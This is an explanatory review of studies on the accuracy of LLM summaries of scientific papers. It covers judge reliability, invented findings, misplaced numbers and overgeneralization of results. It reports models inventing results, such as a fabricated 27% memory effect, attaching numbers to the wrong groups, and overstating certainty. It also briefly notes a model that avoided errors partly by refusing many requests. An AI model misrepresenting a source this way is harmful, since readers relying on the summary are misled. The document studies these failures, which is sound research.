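George and Stuhlmüller then took 200 search queries from Elicit and had models answer each one by summarizing eight abstracts. GPT-4 checked the summaries for sentences that the cited abstracts didn't support. The researchers reviewed about a hundred of its verdicts by hand and agreed with every "supported" verdict but only 66% of the "unsupported" ones, so they multiplied the error counts by two thirds. They also gave each model a critique of its unsupported sentences and asked it to revise the summary.

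| Model | Estimated errors per summary | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Claude 2 | 1.55 | 0.95 |
| Claude Instant | 1.57 | 1.24 |

The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the same method was used to write the critiques and to count the remaining errors. Checking sentence by sentence seemed to matter. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4 to find and correct the false claims in its summary, detected errors rose from 1.55 to 2.13 per summary. These models are long out of date, so the counts are of historical interest, but later LLM judges work in much the same way.

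A year later, judges still missed most errors. Fang and colleagues had seven models write plain-language summaries of 25 biomedical articles, and doctors found 11% of the sentences unfaithful. A judge that approved every sentence would have agreed with the doctors 89% of the time, so raw agreement is nearly useless here. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by scoring agreement no better than chance as 0 and perfect agreement as 1.

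| Judge or metric | Kappa | Unfaithful sentences caught | Share of all sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.35 | 38% | 9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.29 | 40% | 12% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.19 | 17% | 4% |
| SummaC (better version) | 0.13 | 95% | 60% |
| QAFactEval | 0.11 | 91% | 61% |
| QuestEval | 0.01 | 99% | 97% |

SummaC and the question-answering metrics caught nearly all the errors, but only by flagging most of the text. In a trial on 34 sentences, the doctors had agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.48, so even an excellent judge could not have scored close to 1.

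By 2026, an LLM judge could agree with experts about as well as they agreed with each other on at least one scientific task. Jung and colleagues compared AI-written conclusions with Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews of medical evidence. Two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.52 on whether the review supported a claim, and GPT-5.4 mini averaged 0.51 with them. On whether the AI's conclusion covered a key fact, the figures were 0.66 for the experts and 0.70 for the model. This is the strongest evidence so far that an LLM judge can substitute for an expert reader. But the two experts gave a claim the same verdict only 69% of the time, so matching them is a modest standard. Summaries of single papers may also be easier or harder to judge than these conclusions.

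The choice of judge and prompt still makes a difference. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) tested two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, on SummEval, a standard set of news summaries with expert ratings. On consistency with the source, their agreement with the experts was 0.64 and 0.53 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected scale, lower than the experts' agreement with one another. Both models' agreement with the experts on fluency was below zero, possibly because the instructions asked for text without formatting problems and every summary in the set was in lowercase.

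Automatic scores can also change when a summary is reworded without changing its facts. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, had GPT-4o rewrite summaries in ways meant to preserve their meaning, such as swapping in synonyms or turning a statement into an equivalent negative one. Scores from all six metrics changed to some extent. MiniCheck, the small model that Wan and colleagues used to study position effects, was among the most stable but had trouble with the negative statements. No person labeled the summaries, so the test measures how stable the metrics are but not how accurate.

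The same experiment shows why scores from different metrics aren't comparable. On one set of texts based on computer science papers, the average score was 0.03 with BARTScore and 0.72 with UniEval, another metric. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) found in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* that adding harmless sentences with no content raised the scores of most metrics, and that a ChatGPT-based judge was the most robust.

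### Which text to check against

In one of George and Stuhlmüller's examples, a summary stated that family doctors with funds to pay for some hospital services got shorter waiting times for their patients. The checker rejected the claim because the abstract said only that the study had investigated whether they did. The paper may well report that result, in which case the claim might have passed a check against the full text.

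An abstract that misstates its paper causes a worse problem. Suppose the nurse study's abstract states that melatonin "improves sleep in shift workers" and leaves out the dropouts. A summary that repeats this is fully faithful to the abstract, and it can also have perfect coverage if the key points come from the abstract. *RIGOURATE* (2026) checks authors' own wording, using 10,641 claims from abstracts and introductions to measure how far authors exaggerate relative to their evidence.

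Using the abstract as the reference is a bigger problem when summaries are scored by word overlap. A summary that copies the abstract gets a perfect score, while one that also mentions the dropouts reported in the results section loses points for using words the abstract doesn't contain. Even a good abstract is only one of many possible summaries. *References Matter* (2025), a study of how the choice of reference affects such scores, found that human raters typically preferred LLM summaries to the human-written references.

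Checking against the full text solves most of this, but not all. Plain-language summaries often explain terms that specialists already know, and *PlainQAFact* (2025) found many such additions that an annotator could not verify against the abstract. The full paper may not contain them either. If a summary of the nurse study describes melatonin as a hormone that helps regulate sleep, the checker needs an outside source to tell whether that is true.

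Some evaluations measure faithfulness and omission against different texts. Jung and colleagues check whether claims have support anywhere in the Cochrane review, but take their key points only from the authors' conclusions. An AI-written answer can therefore get credit for a correct detail from elsewhere in the review, but lose no points for omitting a caveat that is missing from those conclusions.

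It makes sense to compare a summary of a single paper with both the text the model received and the full paper. The first comparison shows which errors the model introduced. The second shows how far the summary would mislead a reader who relied on it, whether the problem came from the model, the abstract or the PDF parser.

### Scoring each part of a paper separately

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Scientific Summarization Evaluation*, doubted that atomic claims suit scientific writing, where one sentence can hold several linked measurements. A claim such as "the mean vitamin D level was 6.34" means little without the group it describes. Jung and colleagues' rewriting step deals with that problem, but Chen and colleagues used facet-aware scoring instead.

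An LLM first picks out the background, method, result and conclusion in both the reference and the summary. It then compares them part by part, rating the background and conclusion from 1 to 3 and the method and result from 1 to 4. For methods and results, a summary gets 4 if it omits only minor details, 3 if it omits part of the key information, 2 if it mentions none of it, and 1 if it contradicts the reference or has nothing on that part. The overall score is a weighted average:

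$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i \cdot \frac{\text{rating}_i}{\text{maximum}_i}$$

The weights are 0.1 for the background and 0.3 for each of the other parts. Chen and colleagues derived them from the overall scores that one expert gave the summaries.

One example of the ratings uses a study that linked low vitamin D to low zinc. A summary of the study reported a correlation but not its direction, so its result got a 3. The summary also attributed low zinc to an excess of vitamin D instead of a deficiency, so its conclusion got a 1. With full marks for background and method, it would still score 0.73 overall, so the separate ratings are more useful than the total.

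Facet-aware scoring divides the text into four parts. Its scores correlated with expert ratings at up to 0.69 on 500 machine-written summaries of 100 papers, while existing metrics stayed below 0.4. GPT-4 also did much worse when it gave a single rating without dividing the text. The comparison somewhat favors facet-aware scoring, because the experts rated the summaries using the same four parts and rules.

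Chen and colleagues also used the paper's abstract as the correct answer, so their scores share the weakness of any check against an abstract. The scheme also doesn't rate limitations separately, because it counts them as part of the conclusion. To catch omissions, an evaluator could add limitations as a fifth part and compare every part with the full text.

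## Invented claims: how they arise and how often they are found

Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes asking Claude to summarize a paper he had co-written. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The real paper, from 2018, is a qualitative study. Illingworth and his co-author ran poetry workshops with two community groups in Manchester and Bristol, then analyzed the poems to learn what the participants knew and thought about environmental change. The researchers didn't study memory, and the 27% figure doesn't appear in the paper. The summary also gave the wrong year, 2019.

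Illingworth doesn't say whether he gave Claude the paper or only its title, and he identifies the version only as the top model in April 2026. If Claude had only the title, it may have written the summary from memory and guesswork, as models often do when a file is missing. The wrong year is slight evidence for this, since the published article would normally show the right one. The title, which begins "Rhyme and reason", is also slight evidence, because rhyme is a well-known memory aid and a model guessing from those words could easily produce a finding about memory. This is only an inference, but the possibility makes the case weak evidence about how models summarize texts they are given.

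The precise figure is easier to explain because summaries of research often give the main result as a number. After "poetry boosts memory by", a percentage is a very likely continuation even if the source contains none. Illingworth notes that such a figure makes a sentence seem to have been checked, and that he caught the error only because the paper was his own.

### A year of summaries at *Science*

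Models can also make serious errors about papers they have been given. The press team of the *Science* journals, which belong to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), ran published papers through ChatGPT Plus for about a year and released a report in September 2025. Abigail Eisenstadt, the staff writer who led the test, explained it in two interviews, Grammar Girl's *What a 'Science' magazine experiment says about the future of AI* and The Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases* (2025).

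The test began around the start of 2024 and covered about 64 papers. The writers nominated papers that they had already summarized for reporters. ChatGPT then summarized each paper from three prompts, the most detailed of which followed the team's own template for a press brief. Each writer compared the summaries with their original brief and filled in a survey, which included scores from 1 to 5 for how compelling the summary was and whether it could go into the press package. The average scores were between 2 and 3.

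Eisenstadt believes the team used "4.0" throughout, which could mean GPT-4 or GPT-4o. She confirmed that they used no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The results are therefore mainly of historical interest.

One summary was so inaccurate that the writer asked Eisenstadt whether she had put in the right paper, and another shifted to the topic of bacteria in the brain. ChatGPT suggested the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds" for a study that had found a correlation between higher body mass index in childhood and schizophrenia.

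The scores measure whether the team could have used the summaries, so they don't give a rate of invented claims. The writers also knew which summaries were ChatGPT's and were comparing them with their own work, which probably made them harsher. They chose some papers because they were full of jargon or controversial. Eisenstadt defends the lack of blinding by arguing that only someone who knew the paper would notice if, for example, a summary failed to mention that the study was in mice. Leaving the writers unblinded seems reasonable for finding errors, but poor for comparing ChatGPT with people.

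ChatGPT did much better on review articles than on research papers. Eisenstadt attributes this to the fact that a review already interprets the science, so the model only has to restate it. Reviews also usually have fewer dense tables of results for the model to mix up, which may help.

### Wrong numbers and misplaced numbers

A number in a summary can be wrong because the parser damaged it, for example by dropping a minus sign from a table. The number can also come from the model's training data instead of the paper, as may have happened with Illingworth's 2019. Models also make mistakes when they calculate a figure that the source doesn't state.

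Simple copying errors seem to have become rare. *ScientistCrew* (2026) presents a team of AI agents that write research papers, and it reports a manual check of five finished papers, some written by a single agent for comparison. Three of the papers contained 345 numbers, all correct, and a fourth had one wrong number. This suggests that current models can usually copy numbers correctly from one text to another, although the agents were reporting their own experiments, which may be easier than summarizing someone else's.

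Linking a number to what it describes is harder. Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, tested this on 52 papers from five fields, including medicine, civil engineering and agriculture. A meta-analysis pools results from many studies, so it needs exact records of which variable predicted which outcome, by what statistical method and how strongly. Tan and D'Souza converted the papers from PDF to text and asked GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL first for single properties, then for combinations. An answer counted as correct only if every part matched a record an expert had made by hand. The scores below are F1, averaged over both models.

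| What the model had to extract | F1 |
|---|---|
| Country of the study | 0.72 |
| Sample size | 0.70 |
| All variables | 0.44 |
| Study population | 0.35 |
| Pairs of predictor and outcome | 0.26 |
| Pairs with the statistical method | 0.21 |
| Pairs with the method, conditions and effect size | 0.00 |

Many of the wrong answers combined correct details incorrectly. In tasks involving pairs of variables, 15.5% of the 4,430 spurious answers had the right two variables but reversed their roles, so that the outcome became the predictor. Tan and D'Souza think the models often assigned roles by superficial cues, such as which variable came first in the text. When the models processed one paper at a time, 21.6% of the 2,403 spurious answers in the two hardest tasks matched a real pair with a method, effect size or condition from a different analysis. This happened most in papers that used the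 same variables in several analyses or tables.

Suppose the made-up nurse study had a second table showing that nurses under 40 fell asleep 20 minutes sooner on melatonin. A summary that gave 20 minutes as the result for all sixty nurses would attach a real number to the wrong group. A reader who searched the paper for "20 minutes" would find it and might conclude that the summary was right.

The models were even less accurate when calculating figures than when extracting them. They correctly counted the papers with more than 100 participants only 20% of the time. They got the average sample size wrong in over 60% of cases; leaving out one paper is enough to make an average wrong.

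There are reasons to be cautious about the lowest scores. F1 also falls when a model leaves something out, and omissions were often the bigger problem here, so a score of 0.26 doesn't mean that 74% of the answers were invented. One person made all the reference records, and nobody compared them with a second annotator's. The same paper also reports that the models recovered 45% of the complete records from papers with five or fewer of them and 32% from papers with 31 or more, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.00. Tan and D'Souza put the input at roughly 20,000 tokens for each set of nine to eleven papers. That is about 2,000 tokens per paper, far less than a full paper normally takes, so either the figure is a mistake or much of the text was missing.

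*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a study of research on microbes and cancer, reports a more favorable result. On 75 questions, the models' long answers overlapped with one another about as much as experts' answers did, and they covered most of the key points that three experts had made between them. GPT-5 did the scoring. But an overlap score would barely drop if an answer shared most of its points with an expert's and attached one number to the wrong group.

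A short summary of one paper is probably closer to the second task than the first. It needs only a few correct links, usually for the main result, which authors tend to repeat in the abstract and the conclusions. The risk is greater when a service fills in a table with the effect size for every outcome.

### Methods nobody used and details from other papers

The nurse paper states that the nurses took either melatonin or a placebo, but not how the researchers decided which nurses took which. A model could easily describe the study as "a randomized, double-blind trial", because most placebo studies in its training data were. The invented words would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

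In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists who compared human and AI summaries of the literature found that the model sometimes wrongly called its own output a review or a systematic review. A systematic review follows a planned procedure for finding and selecting studies, so calling a summary written on request a systematic review doesn't make it one. The model was probably imitating medical texts that summarize several studies, which often describe themselves this way.

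Models can also garble a method that the authors did use. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), which classifies the errors that experts found in AI answers about papers, includes an answer that wrote $p_x$ instead of the paper's $p_a(x, t)$, and $p_y$ instead of $p_s(y, r')$. Experts also found answers that confused related technical concepts. The cause may be much the same as with misplaced numbers, since similar symbols and terms are easy to swap.

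Details from other papers are the hardest kind of invented claim to document. A checker can see that the summarized paper doesn't contain a detail, but someone has to find the other source to show where it came from. It is plausible that models add details they learned elsewhere. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) found that models often fell back on what they had learned when the prompt contradicted it, though only in an artificial test with simple chains of facts. The detail about bacteria in the brain could have come from another paper, but nobody has traced it to one.

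Invented content is easier to trace when it comes from other papers in the prompt. In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) had five open models write very short summaries of biomedical papers from their abstracts. Each prompt also included the same five examples, which were abstracts of other papers with human-written summaries. Depending on the model, 4% to 13% of the new summaries repeated at least one three-word phrase from the examples. Most of these were probably stock phrases such as "this study shows". But in the worst summary by DeepSeek-R1, every three-word phrase came from the examples, and in the worst by Qwen3, 95% did. Unless those summaries were only a few words long, they can hardly have described the right paper. However, only 0.19% of DeepSeek-R1's summaries took more than a tenth of their three-word phrases from the examples.

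### Whether staying close to the abstract helps

Lyu and Ke mainly studied how far models depart from the wording of the abstract. They compared the models' summaries with 35,626 short summaries, usually one sentence long, that researchers had written about papers in their reference lists. In the human summaries, 46% of the words did not appear in the abstract. For the models, the share ranged from 33% for DeepSeek-R1 to 40% for Llama 4. Length doesn't explain the gap, because Gemma 3's summaries were nearly as short as the human ones and only 35% of their words were new.

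Lyu and Ke never checked whether the summaries were correct, so their results don't show whether the models also invent fewer claims. The similarity scores in the yeast pilot study, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, can't show this either, because copying raises them.

Around 90% of the three-word sequences in these models' summaries were new, which means that the models mostly took single words from the abstract and rearranged them. Copying whole sentences would have left little room to add a 27% memory effect, but rearranging words is enough to cause the errors that Tan and D'Souza found, since a summary can swap the predictor and the outcome using only the paper's own words.

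New words aren't necessarily invented claims. Many in Lyu and Ke's sample, such as "demonstrates", only introduce a finding. The human authors had probably read the full papers, so some of their new words may be accurate details that the abstract left out.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models followed the order of the source more closely than the human writers did and used a less varied vocabulary, yet raters who didn't know who had written each summary judged the human ones more faithful. Most of the source texts weren't scientific papers, and the difference was at most about half a point on a five-point scale, but the result suggests that staying close to the source offers only limited protection against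 invented claims. It probably makes wholly invented findings less likely but does little to prevent wrong links.

### Error rates with 2026 models

*Sci-Surf* (2026) gives the most useful recent figures for summaries of single papers. It describes a service that recommends papers and writes a blog-style digest of each. An LLM judge, DeepSeek-Reasoner, compared 1,000 digests with the full text of the papers and counted critical errors, which substantially misrepresent the paper, separately from minor ones such as imprecise wording.

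| Model and input | Critical errors per digest | Minor errors per digest |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, structured text | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| Gemini, PDF | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Qwen, two versions | over 2 | 1.8 |

An average of 0.22 means that at most 22% of the digests contained a critical error, and fewer if some contained more than one. Using clean, structured text instead of the PDF roughly halved the number of critical errors, which fits the earlier evidence on parsing. The developers had three users review 90 digests and concluded that the judge was reasonably reliable, but any errors it missed would make the true rates higher.

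*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested even newer models, using three tools: Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, and Google's NotebookLM. Each tool was given PDFs of 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. All three recognized the 18 articles in which the plume was important, but they also classified 40% to 79% of the other 84 as substantial, although those articles mention it only in passing. The tools then wrote syntheses of the literature, and two experts who didn't know which tool had written which found them largely accurate.

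Both tests used the same tools and articles, so someone could cite this study either for an error rate of up to 79% or for largely accurate output. Misjudging how important a topic is to a paper is a real error, especially for labeling, but it is different from inventing a result.

Published "hallucination rates" count different things. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports the share of references that didn't correspond to a real publication when models supplied citations for academic writing. The rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. They are weak evidence of how often Haiku would misreport a paper that a user had given it.

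The rate of invented claims also depends on whether it is counted per claim or per answer. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models named software packages that don't exist. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate as a share of all packages mentioned (5.02%, compared with 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the lowest), but the lowest rate as a share of all answers (2.15%). This was mainly because it refused nearly a third of the requests, and a refusal can't contain an invented package. Similarly, a model that writes two-sentence summaries can make fewer errors per summary than one that writes twenty sentences, even if each of its sentences is more likely to be wrong.

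The choice of text to check summaries against can also reverse a ranking. SciNews, one of the collections Liu and colleagues used, contains accounts of scientific papers written for general readers. When the checker accepted only what was in the source, the human summaries scored below the average of the five models. When it also accepted outside knowledge, their scores recovered. The human writers had added background to help readers, and the stricter check counted all of it as invented.

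George and Stuhlmüller's 2023 estimate of 0.84 errors per summary for GPT-4 isn't comparable with Sci-Surf's 0.22 for Gemini, so the difference doesn't mean that models have improved nearly fourfold. The first figure counts unsupported sentences in answers based on eight abstracts, and the second counts only critical errors in digests of one full paper. Adding Gemini's minor errors brings its total to 0.98, higher than GPT-4's. Models have very likely improved, but we can't tell by how much from these two figures. Comparisons within one study are safer, because the papers, the judge and the definition of an error stay the same. Sci-Surf's finding that Gemini made far fewer critical errors than Qwen is therefore more informative than either model's rate by itself.

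## Results stated more broadly or more strongly than in the paper

A summary can get every number right and still overstate the findings, for example by applying a result from the made-up study's sixty night-shift nurses to "people" in general. It can also remove uncertainty, for example by changing "may help" to "helps".

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) is the main study of overgeneralization. It covers 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full-length medical articles. The study began with four models in January 2024 and added six newer ones in March 2025. All ten are now old, so the rates below are mainly of historical interest.

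### Three ways to broaden a claim

Peters and Chin-Yee took 100 abstracts from leading medical journals, such as *The Lancet*, and 100 from multidisciplinary ones, such as *Nature* and *Science*. They looked for three kinds of change between source and summary.

- **From a limited group to a generic statement.** A generic is a present-tense statement about a whole category, without a word such as "some" or "most". Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*, give the example "birds can fly", which holds even though penguins can't. Someone who reads "melatonin helps nurses fall asleep" can't tell whether that means all nurses, most or only a few.
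- **From past to present tense.** "Nurses on melatonin fell asleep sooner" describes one study. "Nurses on melatonin fall asleep sooner" suggests that it will happen again.
- **From description to recommendation.** The same finding becomes "night-shift nurses should take melatonin".

One of Peters and Chin-Yee's examples concerns dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The abstract concluded that, in young people with type 2 diabetes, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. Some participants also took other diabetes drugs, and dulaglutide had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar control in young people with the disease. It left out the dose, the 26 weeks, the placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index, and the conclusion that Peters and Chin-Yee quote does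 not mention safety.

Two people coded each text as "generalized" if its results included at least one generic claim, present-tense claim or recommendation, and as "restricted" otherwise. A third person, who didn't know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them and agreed closely with the others (kappa of 0.79 to 0.95). The counts are therefore dependable, but they are coarse because one broad sentence makes a whole summary "generalized".

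### Results by model

All ten models summarized the medical abstracts, 20 of which already had generalized conclusions. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries had generalized conclusions. One prompt only asked for a summary, another also told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and a third told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. Some models received only the first prompt.

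| Model | Simple prompt | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, put the rate of inaccurate conclusions at up to 73%. That figure comes from the worst combination of model and prompt in the study, Llama 3.3 with the third prompt (93 summaries minus the 20 abstracts that were already generalized).

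Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because none of its versions differed significantly from the abstracts. With so few abstracts, though, a non-significant result is weak evidence of no difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced twice as many generalized conclusions as the abstracts contained (p = 0.064). ChatGPT-4.5 produced just one more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Peters and Chin-Yee count it among the six models that overgeneralized significantly (p = 0.047). Claude still broadened some claims, though fewer than most of the other models, and the number rose with each version.

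Peters and Chin-Yee also conclude that newer models tended to do worse. The cleanest comparison is between the two Llama models, which they ran in the same way. The count rose from 51 for the older model to 89 for the newer one. But ChatGPT-4.5, one of the newest models in the study, did better than GPT-4 Turbo.

The four older models did nearly all their broadening in medicine, where leading journals usually report results in the past tense. Few of the abstracts from multidisciplinary journals could become broader, because 88 of the 100 already had generalized conclusions (108 across all 200 abstracts, minus 20 in medicine). Subtracting in the same way gives 83 to 91 generalized summaries of these abstracts for each model.

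Asking models for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion overall, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant when they try not to, but they add that nobody has tested whether something similar happens in models. A model might also treat "is effective" as accurate, which would explain why the instruction didn't help but not why it made generalized conclusions more likely.

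The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower when the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, was set to 0 rather than 0.7. If half the summaries were generalized at 0.7, about 19% would be generalized at 0. Many chatbot websites don't let users change the temperature.

### What an odds ratio of 4.85 means

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of the 100 full-length medical articles with summaries by experts from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors. The models' summaries were significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalized conclusions, but the experts' summaries were not. The odds of a summary containing generalized conclusions were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

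Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported this as chatbots being "five times more likely" to oversimplify. Utrecht University and the paper's own abstract have "nearly five times". But odds are not probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the effect of an odds ratio depends on the starting rate $p_0$:

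$$p_1 = \frac{4.85 \times \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}}{1 + 4.85 \times \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}}$$

Suppose that 20% of the expert summaries had generalized conclusions. Their odds would be 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives 1.21, and 1.21/2.21 is about 0.55. The models' rate would then be 55%, which is 2.7 times as high, not five. If the experts' rate were 50%, the models' would be 83%, or 1.7 times as high. "Five times as likely" is close to right only when the event is rare. (The 20% is just an illustration, and the conversion is approximate because the statistical model also adjusts for differences between articles.)

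The actual counts for the abstracts show the same gap. Llama 3.3 had an odds ratio of 39, which the paper describes as "39 times". But with the simple prompt, 89 of its summaries were generalized, compared with 20 of the abstracts, or about 4.5 times as many.

The figure of 4.85 also averages very different models, so a different mix of models would have produced a different result. Converting the paper's regression coefficients gives odds ratios of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo when accessed directly, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 400 of the 600 summaries, and Claude wrote none.

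### Whether a broader claim is an error

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that many of these changes are normal in a summary. He argues that abstracts are among the most compressed and cautious parts of a paper, that authors generalize freely in their discussion sections, and that readers expect a summary to include some interpretation. He thinks the study detects departures from the abstract's wording but can't distinguish exaggeration from reasonable inference.

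Peters and Chin-Yee anticipated much of this. They accept that generic claims are often justified and can help the public understand research. They judged only whether the summary went beyond the text, not whether its claims were true or well supported. They argue that if a user asks only for a summary, a broader conclusion is a fault even if it is true and well supported. The distinction between faithfulness and factuality applies here too, and it justifies their measurement.

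The coding doesn't show how much harm a change does, because it gives the same mark to changes as different as those in two DeepSeek summaries. One summary changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a finding about weight-loss surgery and cancer. It kept both the patient group and the comparison with people who had no surgery, so it is hard to see who would be misled. The other covered a procedure for patients with severely reduced blood flow to a limb. The abstract stated that the procedure "was safe and could be performed successfully", and the summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option". The summary's wording implies that the procedure helps patients, while the abstract's wording means only that surgeons can carry it out safely.

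Adding a recommendation, probably the riskiest of the three changes, was rare. With the simple prompt, each of the four older models did so in 3 to 6 of its 200 summaries and removed a recommendation in 4 to 10.

The *Journal Watch* comparison is the best reply to Grawitch because it shows that experts can summarize the same articles without broadening the results much. He counters that summaries for clinicians are a narrow genre, and Peters and Chin-Yee agree that other sources, such as university press offices, might generalize more.

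### How people and models read generic statements

A change of tense matters only if readers interpret the sentence differently. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generics in science communication* with 192 laypeople, who had at most a bachelor's degree, and 240 people with higher degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. Each participant read 18 one-sentence conclusions. Some were generic, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", some were in the past tense, and some had a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants used five-point scales to rate how widely each conclusion applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it. The researchers also put the questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, with 50 runs each.

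Wording had a modest effect. Past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generics on how widely they applied, and hedged versions scored 0.30 points lower. The groups also interpreted the generics differently. The table shows each group's ratings relative to the laypeople's.

| Group | Applies widely | Credible | Likely to follow up or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
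| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

A psychologist who writes a generic sentence may therefore expect the public to read it more cautiously than they do. Using the past tense only partly solves this, because laypeople also read past-tense conclusions more broadly than the psychologists and biomedical researchers did. This weakens the case for one of Peters and Chin-Yee's 2025 recommendations, to have models summarize results in the past tense.

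The models' high ratings may be right. DeepSeek often cited related findings to justify its scores, and training on many papers about statins may give a model good grounds for rating a sentence about them highly. In a summary, though, relying on those other papers can make a single study look stronger than it was.

Peters and colleagues also asked which wording would best report a significant result of medium size. Of the people who picked one, 64% chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its runs. DeepSeek chose it in 4%, though it had rated generics as more widely applicable than any other group had. A model's ratings of sentences seem to be a poor guide to how it would phrase a result, and the study didn't have the models write summaries.

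### Evidence from newer models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of Peters and Chin-Yee's test using models released since mid-2025. Grawitch tried their three prompts on their own article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not reliably get the same kinds of generalization. He calls this result, from a single article, anecdotal.

The closest study is *From 'May' to 'Is'*, in which Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how certain a claim sounds rather than how broad it is. They had models paraphrase single-sentence scientific findings or rewrite them as if for *The New York Times*. GPT-5.4 mini then judged which version sounded more certain, without being told which was the original. In a check with 129 people, GPT-5.4 mini's judgments correlated more strongly with the average human judgment (0.47) than a typical individual's did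 (0.34). The people agreed only weakly with one another, so certainty is hard to measure by any method.

These are the results for the largest model tested from each of three companies, on the newspaper task:

| Model | Certainty changed | More certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

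GPT-5.4 weakened claims twice as often as it strengthened them, so current models don't all exaggerate. Real news articles about the same findings changed the certainty in only 23.9% of cases, although their writers had different goals and more context.

Asking for newspaper style encourages confident wording. Belem and colleagues also ran a test closer to ordinary use, in which five models paraphrased, simplified or summarized 500 abstracts. All five were smaller or older than the models in the table. Certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims that the judge could match between source and output, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. The ratio was highest for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku is a small model and the measure is different, but its result is a reason not to assume that Claude's good record from 2025 still holds. Belem and colleagues treat these results as preliminary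 because they haven't yet checked the judge's verdicts on whole documents against people's.

Their findings on settings and prompts also conflict with the 2025 study. A temperature of 0 made changes in certainty 9% to 20% more common, and most of the extra changes made claims sound more certain. Together, instructions to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty reduced the share of changed paraphrases from 50.6% to 40.1%, and of changed newspaper versions from 64.3% to 41.9%. Only the instruction about certainty removed most of the bias toward stronger claims. Breadth and certainty may respond differently, and the models differed too, but there is no longer good reason to advise users in general to lower the temperature or to avoid asking for accuracy.

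### Possible causes

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest several causes of overgeneralization but tested none of them directly. One is that models learn to overgeneralize from their training texts. This is plausible because 88 of the 100 non-medical abstracts already had generalized conclusions. Patricia Thaine, an AI company founder, told Live Science that simplified science journalism is another source.

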